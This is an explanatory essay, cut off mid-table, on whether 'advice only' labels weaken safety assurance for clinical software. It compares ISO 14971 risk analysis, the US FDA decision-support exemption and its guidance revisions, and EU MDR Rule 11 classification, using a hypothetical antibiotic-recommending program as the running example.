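# Does labelling software as advice only weaken safety assurance? From medical device law to AI agents

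## What safety assurance is, and what calling software advice changes

Safety assurance is the evidence and outside checks, before and after release, that give people reason to trust that a product is acceptably safe. Regulators often require less of it when software only makes recommendations, reasoning that a person makes the decision. Makers seek this lighter treatment with an advice label, an easily written statement that their software informs or recommends and that a person decides. The label's effect on safety depends on how much assurance is lost as a result and whether the person deciding compensates for the loss.

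A program that reads a hospital patient's record and picks one antibiotic closely resembles software described in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). That software uses the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics to recommend a specific approved antibiotic for a clinician to consider. The FDA does not intend to enforce its medical device requirements against such software, within limits set by US law.

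Suppose the program comes in three versions. The first recommends a drug, and a doctor who agrees types the order. The second places the order after the doctor clicks a button to approve it. The third places the order without anyone checking it first. All three can contain the same medical knowledge, but they differ in how much a person has to do before a software mistake leads to a patient getting the wrong drug.

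### The assurance chain

Safety assurance is a chain that runs from intended use through risk analysis, risk controls, evidence and outside review to monitoring after release. Jos van Vroonhoven explains most of it in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*. Van Vroonhoven convened the working group responsible for ISO 14971, the international standard on managing the risks of medical devices. The standard defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", and risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The maker therefore has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, not that the device is harmless.

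The chain starts with the intended use, the purpose that the maker gives the product. It covers the disease, the patients, the users, the setting and the way the product works. For the antibiotic program, it might be "suggests a first antibiotic for adults admitted with suspected pneumonia, for use by hospital doctors". Any use beyond that is misuse, but the standard requires makers to consider misuse that follows from readily predictable human behaviour, including that of professionals. A doctor who accepts recommendations without reading the record is arguably an example, however the software is labelled.

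Risk analysis comes next. The maker lists the ways in which harm could come about and estimates each one, often by splitting the probability of harm, P, into two factors:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that a dangerous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that the situation then leads to harm. The International Organization for Standardization's companion guidance to the standard (ISO, 2020) gives the example of a live wire inside a device. For the wire to endanger the user, the insulation must crack (1 in 100) and fall off (1 in 10), and the user must switch the device on (1 in 10) and remove the cover (1 in 10). Multiplying these probabilities gives a P1 of 1 in 100,000. The probability that the exposed wire then kills the user, P2, is 1 in 1,000, so the risk of death is 1 in 100 million.

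The same arithmetic works for the antibiotic program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it picks a wrong drug for 1 patient in 100, and that a wrong drug harms 1 in 10 of the patients who receive it. The doctor can reject a wrong recommendation before the drug is given. Let *a*, the acceptance rate of wrong advice, be the share of wrong recommendations that the doctor follows. The probability of harm per patient is then 0.01 × *a* × 0.1. The program harms 1 patient in 1,000 if doctors follow every wrong recommendation, and 1 in 10,000 if they catch nine in ten. If the program orders the drug itself, *a* equals 1 unless a pharmacist or nurse steps in.

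On this view, asking for less assurance because a doctor decides relies on *a* being small. If a maker can estimate only one of the two factors, ISO allows it to set the other to 1, which is the cautious choice. By that reasoning, a maker with no figure for *a* should not count the doctor as reducing the risk.

After the analysis, the maker adds risk controls, verifies that each one is in place and works, and estimates the risk again. The record of these steps is the evidence. The standard sets no level of acceptable risk, so the maker writes its own criteria in advance and compares the remaining risk with them, which is a good reason to have an outsider review the work. In the European Union, the outsider is a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses higher-risk devices before sale. The depth of its review depends on the device's class. EU law sorts devices into four classes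 by their intended purpose and inherent risks, according to a 2025 reform proposal published by the Council of the European Union.

The maker writes the product's intended use, which helps determine its legal status. That status determines how much evidence outsiders see, so a label can reduce that evidence even if the code doesn't change.

The last part of safety assurance is monitoring after release. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, treats risk management as a continuous process throughout a device's life. Makers must use what they learn after release to update their risk estimates and, if necessary, change their controls. ISO 14971 also requires them to seek this information actively. Monitoring matters more for a program that recommends antibiotics than for most products,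 because bacteria become resistant, which can make a sound recommendation wrong even when the software hasn't changed.

### Why warnings come last

Makers must choose risk controls in an order of priority, which is the same in the European Union regulation and ISO 14971. Safe design comes first, then protective measures such as guards and alarms, then information for safety, which means warnings, instructions and training. ISO illustrates the order with a single-use syringe that someone might reuse on another patient. A syringe that destroys itself after use is safe design, a clear sign that it has been used is a protective measure, and a printed warning against reuse is information for safety.

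The ranking follows how well each kind of control generally works. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors explains that labelling and training rank low because users have to remember the information or look it up, the labelling may not be at hand when they need it, and what they learned in training fades. ISO allows makers to rely on information only once they have found that other measures can't practicably reduce the risk further.

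For the antibiotic program, safe design could mean software that cannot recommend a drug listed among the patient's allergies. A protective measure could be an alert when the kidney results are missing. The instruction "Check the allergy list before you order" would be information for safety.

An advice label belongs to this last and weakest kind, and often barely qualifies. ISO distinguishes information for safety, meaning instructions on what to do or avoid, from the disclosure of residual risk, which describes the remaining danger. Makers must also verify that information for safety works. A line such as "this software supports clinical judgement and does not replace it" gives the doctor no action to take and names no danger. It mostly describes how the maker hopes the doctor and the software will divide the work.

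The order of controls does not always favour keeping a person involved, though. The FDA's examples of safe design include automating tasks that people tend to get wrong by hand. A doctor who retypes a recommended order can pick the wrong dose from a menu. A program that places the order itself prevents that mistake, but it also removes the doctor's chance to refuse the recommendation.

### A label and a restriction

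An advice-only restriction is a technical limit that prevents software from acting. People easily confuse it with an advice label, which states the software's role without limiting what it can do, because both are called "advice only".

Hospital software can already restrict a program to reading patient records. HL7, which writes standards for exchanging health data, separates the permissions to create, read, update, delete and search entries in a patient's record. Under an earlier version of HL7's *SMART App Launch*, a program can receive permission to read and search everything about one patient but not to write anything. The server that holds the records can grant fewer permissions than the program requests. In HL7's *CDS Hooks*, a standard for decision support inside health records, the sample access token covers only reading and expires after 300 seconds.

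The three versions of the antibiotic program also have close technical counterparts. HL7 describes an "information card", which gives the user text to read, and a "suggestion card", which adds a button that enters the suggested change in the record system. It also describes "system actions", which take effect without the user's involvement. One HL7 proposal uses them to carry details of insurance coverage, which is very different from ordering drugs, but the mechanism exists.

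Two products with the same advice label can differ in what they are able to do. If a product that recommends orders also has permission to write them, only the maker's choices keep it from placing them, and an update could change that overnight. If it has read-only access, it cannot place an order until the hospital grants it permission. An outsider can check this restriction by looking at the permissions or trying to send an order. Checking whether the label is true takes longer, because someone has to watch how doctors use the product.

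A restriction reliably stops an order that nobody approved, but it does nothing about a wrong recommendation that a doctor believes. The standard for medical device software, IEC 62304, covers harm from such recommendations. As ISO quotes it, makers must consider "misleading information that could cause inappropriate treatment to be administered". The approval button is a protective measure, since no order goes out without a click, but how well it protects patients depends on how carefully the doctor reads the recommendation before clicking.

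### The case for asking less of advice

One good reason to treat advice more lightly is that a trained person knows things the software doesn't. The FDA describes clinicians weighing a recommendation together with other information and factors they are aware of. For example, a hospital patient may have mentioned a rash after penicillin that nobody wrote down, or she may look much sicker than her results suggest. A program that works from the record alone will miss both.

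A doctor can also refuse advice. In the arithmetic above, any value of *a* below 1 reduces harm, so a doctor who rejects half of the wrong recommendations halves the harm. It would be strange for regulators to ignore this safeguard and require the same of the version that recommends as of the version that places orders on its own.

Review also takes time and money, and some useful tools would never reach patients if every one of them had to go through it. One FDA example of software that can stay outside device regulation is a notice that a patient with asthma should not get a certain type of beta-blocker. Without the notice, the doctor decides from memory. A textbook gives the same advice, and its publisher doesn't have to run a clinical trial. EU law reflects the same trade-off by requiring makers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

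This argument is persuasive for the asthma notice, where the doctor can see the reason for the advice and check it in seconds. It gets weaker as the advice becomes harder to check. To judge whether the antibiotic program's recommendation is good, a doctor may have to go back through the record, which is the work the program was supposed to save. Knowing more than the software also helps only if the doctor stops to use that knowledge. The argument therefore depends on the value of *a*, which somebody has to measure.

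### Four claims to test

"The advice label weakens safety assurance" is really four claims, and some could be true while others are false.

1. The label leads to fewer checks before release. This does damage only if the missing checks would have found real faults, and if makers don't run them anyway.
2. The label leads to less monitoring after release. Hospitals and doctors might still notice failures, but someone has to collect the reports and be able to change the product.
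3. The label puts more weight on human review than human review can bear. This depends on *a*, which researchers have measured in experiments.
4. The label moves loss from the maker to the user. Its link to safety is indirect: a maker who pays for harm has a reason to prevent it, and a maker who doesn't pay has less of one.

A maker could skip outside review and still monitor its product well. Even if doctors caught most of the bad advice, they could still bear the consequences of any they missed.

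Some people who work with makers already hold the last two claims. In Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop*, Ankeet Tanna, a consultant at the firm, argues that makers of medical AI use clinician review to shift risk from their products to users and to stay in a low device class. Tanna would rather see makers gather more evidence and then claim that clinicians can rely on the output. This is informed opinion, as Tanna gives no count of how many makers do this. Hardian Health also sells advice to such makers and holds up one of its own clients as a model.

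One of Tanna's complaints, however, is easy to check against any product. Makers often leave unclear whether clinicians may rely on the output or should first examine the facts themselves. If the maker of the antibiotic program asks doctors to "review" each choice without explaining whether that means a glance or a fresh reading of the record, it will be hard to settle afterwards whether a doctor who missed a wrong drug did the job badly or did what the maker expected.

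## How US law exempts decision support for clinicians

The 21st Century Cures Act, which the US Congress passed in December 2016, removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device, including software that helps clinicians decide how to prevent, diagnose or treat disease. Makers can sell such software without asking the FDA first, and they are exempt from most other duties of a device maker.

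The exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and its text is in the U.S. Code's *Title 21*. Software has to meet four criteria to qualify:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a "signal acquisition system", such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and guidelines.
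3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on any of them when deciding about an individual patient.

This test does not use the word "advice". A program that analyses X-rays is still a device even if its maker labels it "for advice only". But the criteria all concern what the maker intends the software to do, so the maker's description of it matters a great deal.

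The test applies to each function of a product separately. If a hospital program has one exempt function and one that is a device, the FDA cannot regulate the exempt function, but it can consider how that function affects the safety of the device function.

Congress defined few of these terms, so makers rely on the FDA's guidance on decision support software to learn how the agency interprets them. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one from 6 January. The only change the FDA records is that it removed a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. The guidance doesn't bind the agency or makers, but it shows which products the agency intends to pursue.

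### What the software may read

Criteria 1 and 2 divide software by its inputs. Exempt software may analyse a single blood glucose result from a laboratory, which is medical information, but not the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor, which is a pattern. The FDA also lets exempt software use a radiologist's written report but not the scan, and a clinician's note of an abnormal heart rhythm but not the trace that shows it. In most of the permitted cases, a person or a regulated device has turned the raw signal into a finding before the software receives it.

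It is hard to tell where a few readings become a pattern. Five successive intervals between heartbeats count as a pattern even when they are stored in the patient's record, and so do hourly oxygen readings, but routine vital signs from separate visits generally don't. When a lawyer at a 2022 webinar asked where the line falls, FDA staff gave no number and suggested thinking of what clinicians tell each other in a hallway. One might mention that a patient's blood pressure is rising, but wouldn't go through hundreds of measurements.

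The 2026 guidance relaxes this hallway test. Information can now count as medical information even if clinicians don't commonly discuss it, as long as "well-understood and accepted sources", such as textbooks or peer-reviewed studies, support its relevance to patient care.

The FDA illustrates its boundaries with pairs of nearly identical products. One pair starts with the antibiotic software described earlier, which the agency does not intend to regulate. If the same software also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it fails criterion 1 and the FDA will regulate it. Spectroscopy identifies substances by how they interact with light or other radiation. Few doctors could check a spectrum themselves, although they can compare a list of earlier antibiotics with the record.

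Software that fails criterion 1 is a device only if it also fits the general legal definition of one, as the law firm Akin Gump points out in *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022). A developer would have trouble arguing that software that diagnoses infections falls outside that definition.

### One recommendation or several

Under criterion 3, the FDA accepts a list of options, ranked or not, but does not accept "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". A program that offers three drugs in order of preference therefore meets the criterion, but would not if it named only the first drug.

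FDA staff said in 2022 that people are more likely to accept a recommendation without considering other information when it is the only one the software offers. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion too readily. Staff set no minimum number of options, but they thought a lone recommendation to do nothing would count as a single directive.

Medicine sometimes has only one good answer. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the 2022 guidance seemed to require developers to list several options even in those cases. The 2026 guidance deals with this through enforcement discretion, a regulator's stated choice not to enforce rules that still apply. Software that gives one recommendation still fails criterion 3, so it is still a device. But if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend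 to enforce its requirements. FDA staff confirmed in a public briefing in March 2026 that the same policy covers software that gives a single risk score, where one score is clinically appropriate (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026).

A product sold under enforcement discretion is still a device, but the regulator has chosen not to enforce the rules for now. To the maker, this feels much like exemption at first. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) ask why the agency didn't read criterion 3 more generously instead, and point out that discretion leaves it free to change its mind.

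Covington observes that the FDA also hasn't defined "clinically appropriate". The maker is the first to decide that no other option would be appropriate.

Criterion 3 also explains why software for patients is still a device. Congress exempted recommendations "to a health care professional", which the FDA takes to mean someone with a licence, registration or certificate to provide care, such as a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. An app that tells people with diabetes how much insulin to take with a meal is therefore still a device, however clearly it explains its reasoning. This limit fits the argument for regulating advice lightly, which depends on a trained person being able to spot a mistake. The FDA leaves some patient software unregulated under other policies. FDA staff explained in 2022 that one of these policies covers apps that help people manage a condition without suggesting specific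 treatments.

### Time to think

Criterion 4 requires that the professional can review the basis for a recommendation. To judge this, the FDA considers how much the software automates and how urgent the decision is. It regards software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as failing the criterion, because a clinician probably won't have time to review the basis independently.

The FDA's best-known pair of examples involves two programs that predict a patient's risk of heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. Both give the risk as a single number. The FDA intends to regulate the program that predicts risk over the next 24 hours, but not the one that predicts long-term risk. A doctor can look into a high long-term risk at the patient's next appointment, but has to act on a high 24-hour risk right away.

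At the 2026 briefing, Aneesh Deoras of the FDA said that some predictions of harm within 24 hours could still meet criterion 4. Alerts and software for intensive care are not automatically devices either. It depends on whether clinicians have time to consider the basis of the recommendation. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, clearly doesn't meet the criterion.

The table gives some of the other pairs, with the failed criterion marked in Faruq and Deoras's (2026) slides for *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. Every product in the first column fails criterion 3 because it gives one answer, but falls under enforcement discretion.

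| Software the FDA leaves alone | Change that brings it under oversight | Criterion it then fails |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term cardiovascular risk score | Adds genetic variants with no established relevance | 1 and 2 |
| Treatment plan for cognitive impairment | Analyses brain scans | 1 |
| Summary and diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image itself | 1 |
| Care pathway for chronic low back pain | Covers acute back pain after an injury | 4 |
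| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care | 4 |

The FDA is treating *a* from the earlier arithmetic, the share of wrong recommendations that doctors follow, as too high for doctors in a hurry to be a reliable check. That seems sensible, but risk also depends on how severe the harm is, and none of the four criteria directly addresses severity. A ranked list of cancer drugs can be exempt, even though a poor choice could shorten a patient's life by months.

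### What a maker has to show, and to whom

For criterion 4, the FDA recommends that makers disclose four kinds of information:

- the intended use, including which professionals and patients the software is for
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the maker developed and validated the algorithm, including the data and study results
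- facts about the individual patient that bear on the recommendation, including missing or unexpected data

Two of the agency's examples show how much can depend on disclosure. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and give the doctor a ranked list of approved treatments. The cancer program is exempt because its maker supplies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each and identifies those that best match the patient. The depression program is a device because its maker doesn't provide the full reports, identify the studies that best match the patient or show the warnings on the drug labels. Adding this information could make the program exempt without any change to how it ranks the drugs.

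FDA staff said in 2026 that a program using a large language model, the technology behind AI chatbots, may meet criterion 4 if it lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations. They did not say what such a program would have to display, which is a significant gap because a model can produce a fluent explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer.

Makers normally judge for themselves whether their software meets the criteria. Neither the statute nor the guidance requires them to apply for the exemption. They can ask the FDA for its view of a product, but FDA staff describe this as optional. Akin Gump advises developers to document their own analysis, which is prudent but doesn't submit that analysis to outside review.

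The FDA notes that developers may in some cases need usability testing, which means watching people use the product, to find out whether clinicians can actually review the recommendations. When someone asked at the 2026 briefing what evidence would be suitable, FDA staff did not suggest anything specific, but said the agency may ask for information on such testing if it questions whether a product meets criterion 4.

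A maker can therefore follow every disclosure recommendation without measuring *a*. The validation studies on the list measure how well the algorithm performs, not how often a doctor notices that it is wrong. Criterion 4 requires that the doctor have an opportunity to review, but it doesn't test whether the doctor takes that opportunity on a busy ward.

### The antibiotic program

Take the first version of the antibiotic program, which only recommends a drug for suspected pneumonia.

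The software meets criterion 1 as long as it uses only written reports and individual test results. It may process a laboratory report that names the bacterium or a radiology report that says the chest X-ray shows pneumonia, but not the X-ray itself or the raw signal from the instrument that identified the bacterium. It meets criterion 2 if it works from ordinary patient information, drug labels and treatment guidelines.

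The program fails criterion 3 because it names one drug. The FDA's antibiotic example suggests that enforcement discretion will cover it, but FDA staff said at the briefing that the example assumes only one output is clinically appropriate. Doctors can often treat pneumonia with any of several antibiotics. If two would suit a particular patient and the program shows only one, it arguably falls outside the policy, and the maker would then have an unauthorised device on the market.

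The maker can easily avoid this problem by showing a ranked list. The FDA counts software that lists guideline-based treatment options for adults with pneumonia symptoms as meeting the first three criteria. The statute would then exempt a program that shows its first choice followed by two alternatives, if it also met criterion 4. A doctor who always takes the first entry would write the same prescriptions with either design.

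Whether the program meets criterion 4 depends partly on how ill the patients are. If a patient is stable, the doctor has time to read the reasons for the program's advice. A patient with pneumonia and sepsis needs antibiotics urgently, so software for that decision would probably fail the criterion. The maker could limit the intended use to stable patients, but that wording would not by itself stop a doctor from using the program for a sicker one.

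The third version fails criteria 3 and 4 because it replaces the doctor's judgement and places orders without anyone checking them first. The second version, with its approval button, is harder to classify. A doctor still decides, but the FDA considers the level of automation and hasn't said how much it allows.

### Taking the exemption back

The U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes the FDA, withdraw the exemption from particular software. The Secretary must first find that using the software would be "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences", then publish a proposed order with the reasons and evidence, and allow at least 30 days for public comment. A final order makes the software a device again.

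In making the finding, the Secretary has to consider four things:

- how likely and how severe the harm to patients would be if the software didn't perform as intended
- how far the maker intends the software to support a professional's judgement
- whether the professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the recommendation
- who will use the software, and where

The severity of harm first matters at this stage. The procedure is a reasonable safeguard against regulators acting on a hunch, but it also requires the government to collect evidence of danger from products that the FDA doesn't oversee. Separately, software that meets the legal criteria for the highest-risk class of devices can't use the exemption.

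None of these steps protects a maker that relies on the FDA's policy of enforcement discretion. Its product is already a device, so the FDA can end that policy without finding that anyone is likely to be harmed.

### How the boundaries moved

The FDA has interpreted the same statutory text in different ways. Its first draft guidance, in December 2017, proposed enforcement discretion for some software for patients but for no other decision support outside the exemption, according to Akin Gump's *New Draft Policy on Clinical Decision Support Software*.

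The second draft, in September 2019, used a grid from an international forum of device regulators. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Overhauls Its Draft Guidance on Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software* (2019) reproduces it. The grid assigns software a risk level from I to IV based on whether it informs care, drives it, or treats or diagnoses, and on whether the patient's condition is non-serious, serious or critical. The FDA proposed not to enforce its rules against software that only informed care for non-serious conditions, such as a program that suggests which allergens might be causing a patient's symptoms. Morgan Lewis' *FDA Goes Back to the Drawing Board on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019) describes a similar limit for software used by patients. This approach had the merit of taking into account how serious the patient's condition was.

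The final guidance of September 2022 dropped both the grid and the proposed discretion. It also treated single recommendations, risk scores and support for time-critical decisions as failing criterion 3. Akin Gump concluded that various products that had looked exempt under the 2019 draft were no longer exempt.

The 2026 guidance again frees much software that gives a single recommendation, and some that gives risk scores, from regulation, mostly because the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules against it. But the guidance moves one cancer example out of the device category altogether. In 2022, FDA staff classed software as a device if it used a patient's diagnosis and biopsy results to identify a specific approved chemotherapy drug. The FDA now exempts software that meets criterion 4 and uses the same information to tell the doctor that the patient belongs to the group for which such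 a drug is approved, although a doctor might not notice the difference in wording.

The exemption still excludes software that analyses images or signals, and software for patients, because they don't count as professionals. The agency moved its main discussion of urgency from criterion 3 to criterion 4, which makes little practical difference because software must meet both. Gonzalez and Newberger see a real change in the disclosures for criterion 4. They considered the 2022 version almost impossible to satisfy, and the new one lets makers describe their algorithms more generally.

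### Was the FDA too strict, or is it now too lax?

Much of the pressure for change came from people who thought the 2022 guidance went further than the law. In an April 2024 letter on the website of the Senate HELP Committee (2024), which handles health legislation, Senator Bill Cassidy accused the FDA of ignoring Congress and expanding its authority without finding that the software was likely to cause serious harm. Cassidy also asked what evidence the agency had on automation bias.

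The FDA's guidance offers little evidence for its concern about automation bias. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that the agency supports the concern with a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute, and still cites only that paper in 2026. Researchers have run many experiments on automation bias, so the agency may be right about the problem despite documenting it poorly.

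Software makers objected too. In a 2023 petition, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, a trade group, described the guidance as an "end run around" the Cures Act (RAPS, *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*). The coalition wanted the FDA to accept single recommendations and to stop treating urgency as an automatic reason for regulation (Epstein Becker Green, *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Trade Group Pushes Back on FDA's Clinical Decision Support Guidance*). Barbara Evans, a law professor, filed a second petition that July (McCarty, 2023, *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal*).

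These critics have the stronger argument on single recommendations. The statute doesn't set a minimum number of options. Covington explains that the FDA seemed to rely on the plural "recommendations", but a program that gives each patient's doctor one recommendation still produces many recommendations in a day.

The FDA's position on urgency is stronger, though the text of the law also supports the critics' reading. Criterion 4 requires software to enable an independent review, and it is hard to see how software can do that for a doctor who has no time to review anything. But critics can point to the procedure for withdrawing an exemption, where Congress made a "reasonable opportunity" for review one of the factors to weigh. Congress may have expected some urgent software to remain exempt until the government had made its case.

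The 2026 guidance drew the opposite complaint. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research more than ever*, published in the health news outlet STAT, Goodman and Morgan (2026) warn that many generative AI tools could now reach clinics without FDA vetting, including some that would probably have needed it before. They also doubt that explaining a recommendation is enough. Someone has to find out how much information to give a doctor, when and in what form, because too little could let a patient's problem go unnoticed and too much could hide important details. Researchers could study this, but they would depend on companies to share data voluntarily.

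Covington sees no fundamental deregulatory shift, since most of the old policy survives, and Goodman and Morgan don't estimate how many tools the change affects. But their worry about explanations doesn't depend on that number, because it applies even to software that was already exempt. Even Gonzalez and Newberger, who think the FDA has at times been too cautious about low-risk software, see possible risks to patients from risk scores and likely diagnoses that nobody has properly validated.

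Cassidy and the coalition are mostly concerned with what Congress allowed the FDA to regulate, while Goodman and Morgan are mostly concerned with whether the tools are safe. The FDA could have overstepped the law in 2022 and still have been right that doctors too easily accept an answer when software gives only one. If so, the remedy would be for Congress to change the statute or for the government to use the withdrawal procedure, both slower than rewriting guidance.

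The FDA has rewritten its guidance quickly, publishing neither the 2022 reversal nor the 2026 one as a draft for comment. Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) notes that the agency's own rules generally require it to invite comments before major changes, and that opponents might challenge the new guidance in court on that ground. Later FDA leaders could also try to reverse the 2026 guidance without inviting comments. If they succeeded, the maker of an antibiotic program that gives a single answer would need authorisation for a product that hospitals were already using.

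## How European law classifies software that informs medical decisions

Under Rule 11 of the European Medical Device Regulation, software falls into a higher risk class if it supplies information for a diagnosis or a treatment decision. This is almost the opposite of the approach in the United States, where software can escape device regulation because it only advises a professional. If the maker of the antibiotic program labels it "for information only", the label describes a use that Rule 11 covers.

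EU law has no equivalent of the four US criteria that exclude decision support software from the definition of a device. Manufacturers and regulators argue mostly about which class a program belongs in, because the class determines whether anyone outside the company reviews the program before sale.

### Prescribing software as a device

In December 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on prescribing software in case C-329/16. Snitem, a French trade association, and Philips France had challenged a French rule that required national certification for software that helps doctors prescribe. Philips sold such a program for intensive care, and it already carried the CE mark, a maker's declaration that a device complies with EU law.

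The Court held that software is a device if it uses an individual patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses, whether or not it acts on the patient's body. Software that only stores or transmits data is not a device. If a product combines several functions, device law covers only the medical ones. The antibiotic program is therefore almost certainly a device in the EU, even if a doctor makes every decision.

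This put little burden on makers at the time, because the directive then in force placed most stand-alone software in class I, the lowest class, where makers certify their own products. The Medical Device Regulation replaced that directive in May 2021 and introduced Rule 11.

### Four classes and what a notified body adds

The classes, from lowest to highest, are I, IIa, IIb and III. Even class I is much stricter on paper than the US exemption. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026) says that the same general safety and performance requirements apply to software in every class. (COCIR is the European trade association for makers of medical imaging, radiotherapy and health IT products, so its members would benefit from lower classes.) Makers of class I software must analyse risks, gather evidence and monitor the product, but nobody outside the company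 checks this before sale.

From class IIa upwards, a notified body examines the maker's quality system and technical documentation. It samples the documentation of representative products in classes IIa and IIb, and assesses each device in class III. Makers of higher-class devices also have to report more often. Class III devices usually need a clinical investigation (a study of the device in patients), with exceptions such as some changes to devices already on the market.

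If a company's only product is the antibiotic program, the notified body would sample that program and read its risk analysis, including any claim that doctors will catch wrong choices. The notified body could ask what supports that claim.

### Rule 11 as it stands

Rule 11 puts software in class IIa if it provides "information which is used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes". The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if it could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body's processes is in class IIa, or IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other software is in class I, but in COCIR's view the rule has almost eliminated class I software.

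Rule 11 considers only what a decision could do to the patient, not whether a doctor might catch a wrong recommendation. This amounts to setting *a*, the share of wrong recommendations that doctors follow, at 1. Unlike the US criteria, Rule 11 also makes the class depend on how severe the harm could be. Software that ranks cancer drugs can be exempt in the US, but in the EU a notified body must assess it because it informs a treatment decision.

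Critics inside the EU institutions and in industry have objected to treating every program this way. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the EU's evaluation found "unnecessary up-classification" in some cases, particularly where software contributes only indirectly to a decision or has little effect on patients.

In practice, very little software is in class III, the top class. In April 2026, COCIR found only three class III software products in EUDAMED, the EU's device database. All three program implanted nerve stimulators and are in class III because of the implant, not Rule 11. Even if the database was incomplete, plenty of software informs decisions that could kill a patient, so manufacturers and notified bodies probably don't apply Rule 11's wording about death literally.

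### Inform, drive, treat or diagnose

Guidance accounts for part of the gap. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the national authorities, revised its software guidance, MDCG 2019-11, in June 2025. The guidance isn't binding, but manufacturers and notified bodies use it to decide whether software is a device and which class it belongs in. For Rule 11, it draws on the grid that the FDA borrowed for its 2019 draft and later dropped.

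That grid comes from a 2014 document, N12, by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). It sets the seriousness of the patient's situation against how much the software's information matters to the decision, for which N12 defines three grades:

- Software **informs** clinical management if it sets out options or brings information together, and nothing it provides will trigger immediate or near-term action.
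- It **drives** clinical management if it aids treatment or diagnosis, picks up early signs of disease or guides what to do next.
- It **treats or diagnoses** if someone will use its output to act at once or soon, for example to give a therapy.

Software that diagnoses a critical condition is at level IV, the highest, and software that informs decisions about a non-serious condition is at level I. MDCG 2019-11 maps these levels to EU classes, none lower than class IIa.

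It is often unclear whether software informs or drives. The antibiotic program supports the use of a medicine, which is one of N12's examples of driving. If it showed three drugs instead of one, the maker could say it only informs the doctor of options. But the doctor will order one of those drugs within the hour, and software that informs isn't supposed to trigger near-term action. COCIR adds that N12 is unclear about whether software must both offer options and aggregate information to count as informing, or whether either is enough. If it must do both, most current software counts as driving, since it often gives a single conclusion.

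In 2025 the IMDRF published N81, a document on describing medical software and the risks particular to it. N81 bases the assessment of risk on a fuller description of what the software does, for whom and in what setting, and doesn't replace the old grid with a new one. According to COCIR, it places less weight on whether software informs or drives decisions and more on practical control and oversight. That makes it better for understanding a product, but a legislator who needs four classes can't simply copy it into a statute.

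### The Commission's proposed Rule 11

The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro* (2025) diagnostic devices appeared on 16 December 2025. The new Rule 11 is in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025). It starts by putting software in class I if its output "confers a clinical benefit" and serves a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. Then come the exceptions, which depend on what the output is for:

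- **Class III:** a critical situation with a risk of death or irreversible deterioration.
- **Class IIb:** a serious situation with a risk of serious deterioration or surgery, or driving clinical management in a critical situation.
- **Class IIa:** a non-serious situation, driving clinical management in a serious situation, or informing it in a critical or serious one.

Nada Alkhayat, a policy officer at the European Commission, said the change is meant to make classes follow clinical risk more closely, keep software with little effect on patients out of the high classes, and align the rule with the IMDRF's grid (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*).

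Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), published three days after the proposal came out, lists software among the products that would move to lower classes. It describes the key benefit for devices that move down as no longer needing a notified body.

COCIR reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that class I "appears not possible" under the proposed rule. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, likewise welcomes the aim of putting more software in class I in *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026), but concludes that the draft doesn't achieve it. Both associations want a softer text, so they have a reason to describe this one as harsh, but anyone can check their reading against the wording.

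The draft's wording supports this reading. Every situation is critical, serious or non-serious, and the draft has an exception for each, so no software is left in class I. The exceptions also overlap, and when several apply, EU law requires the highest class. Software that only informs doctors in a critical situation fits the class IIa exception, but it can also fit the class III exception, which would put it in class III. On this reading, the phrases about informing and driving have almost no effect on the class, which is a good reason to doubt that the Commission intended it.

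The draft makes more sense as a grid that someone has written out in sentences. Suppose the exceptions that mention only a situation are meant for software that treats or diagnoses. The classes then match the IMDRF's levels almost cell by cell:

| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives management | Informs management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Level IV, class III | Level III, class IIb | Level II, class IIa |
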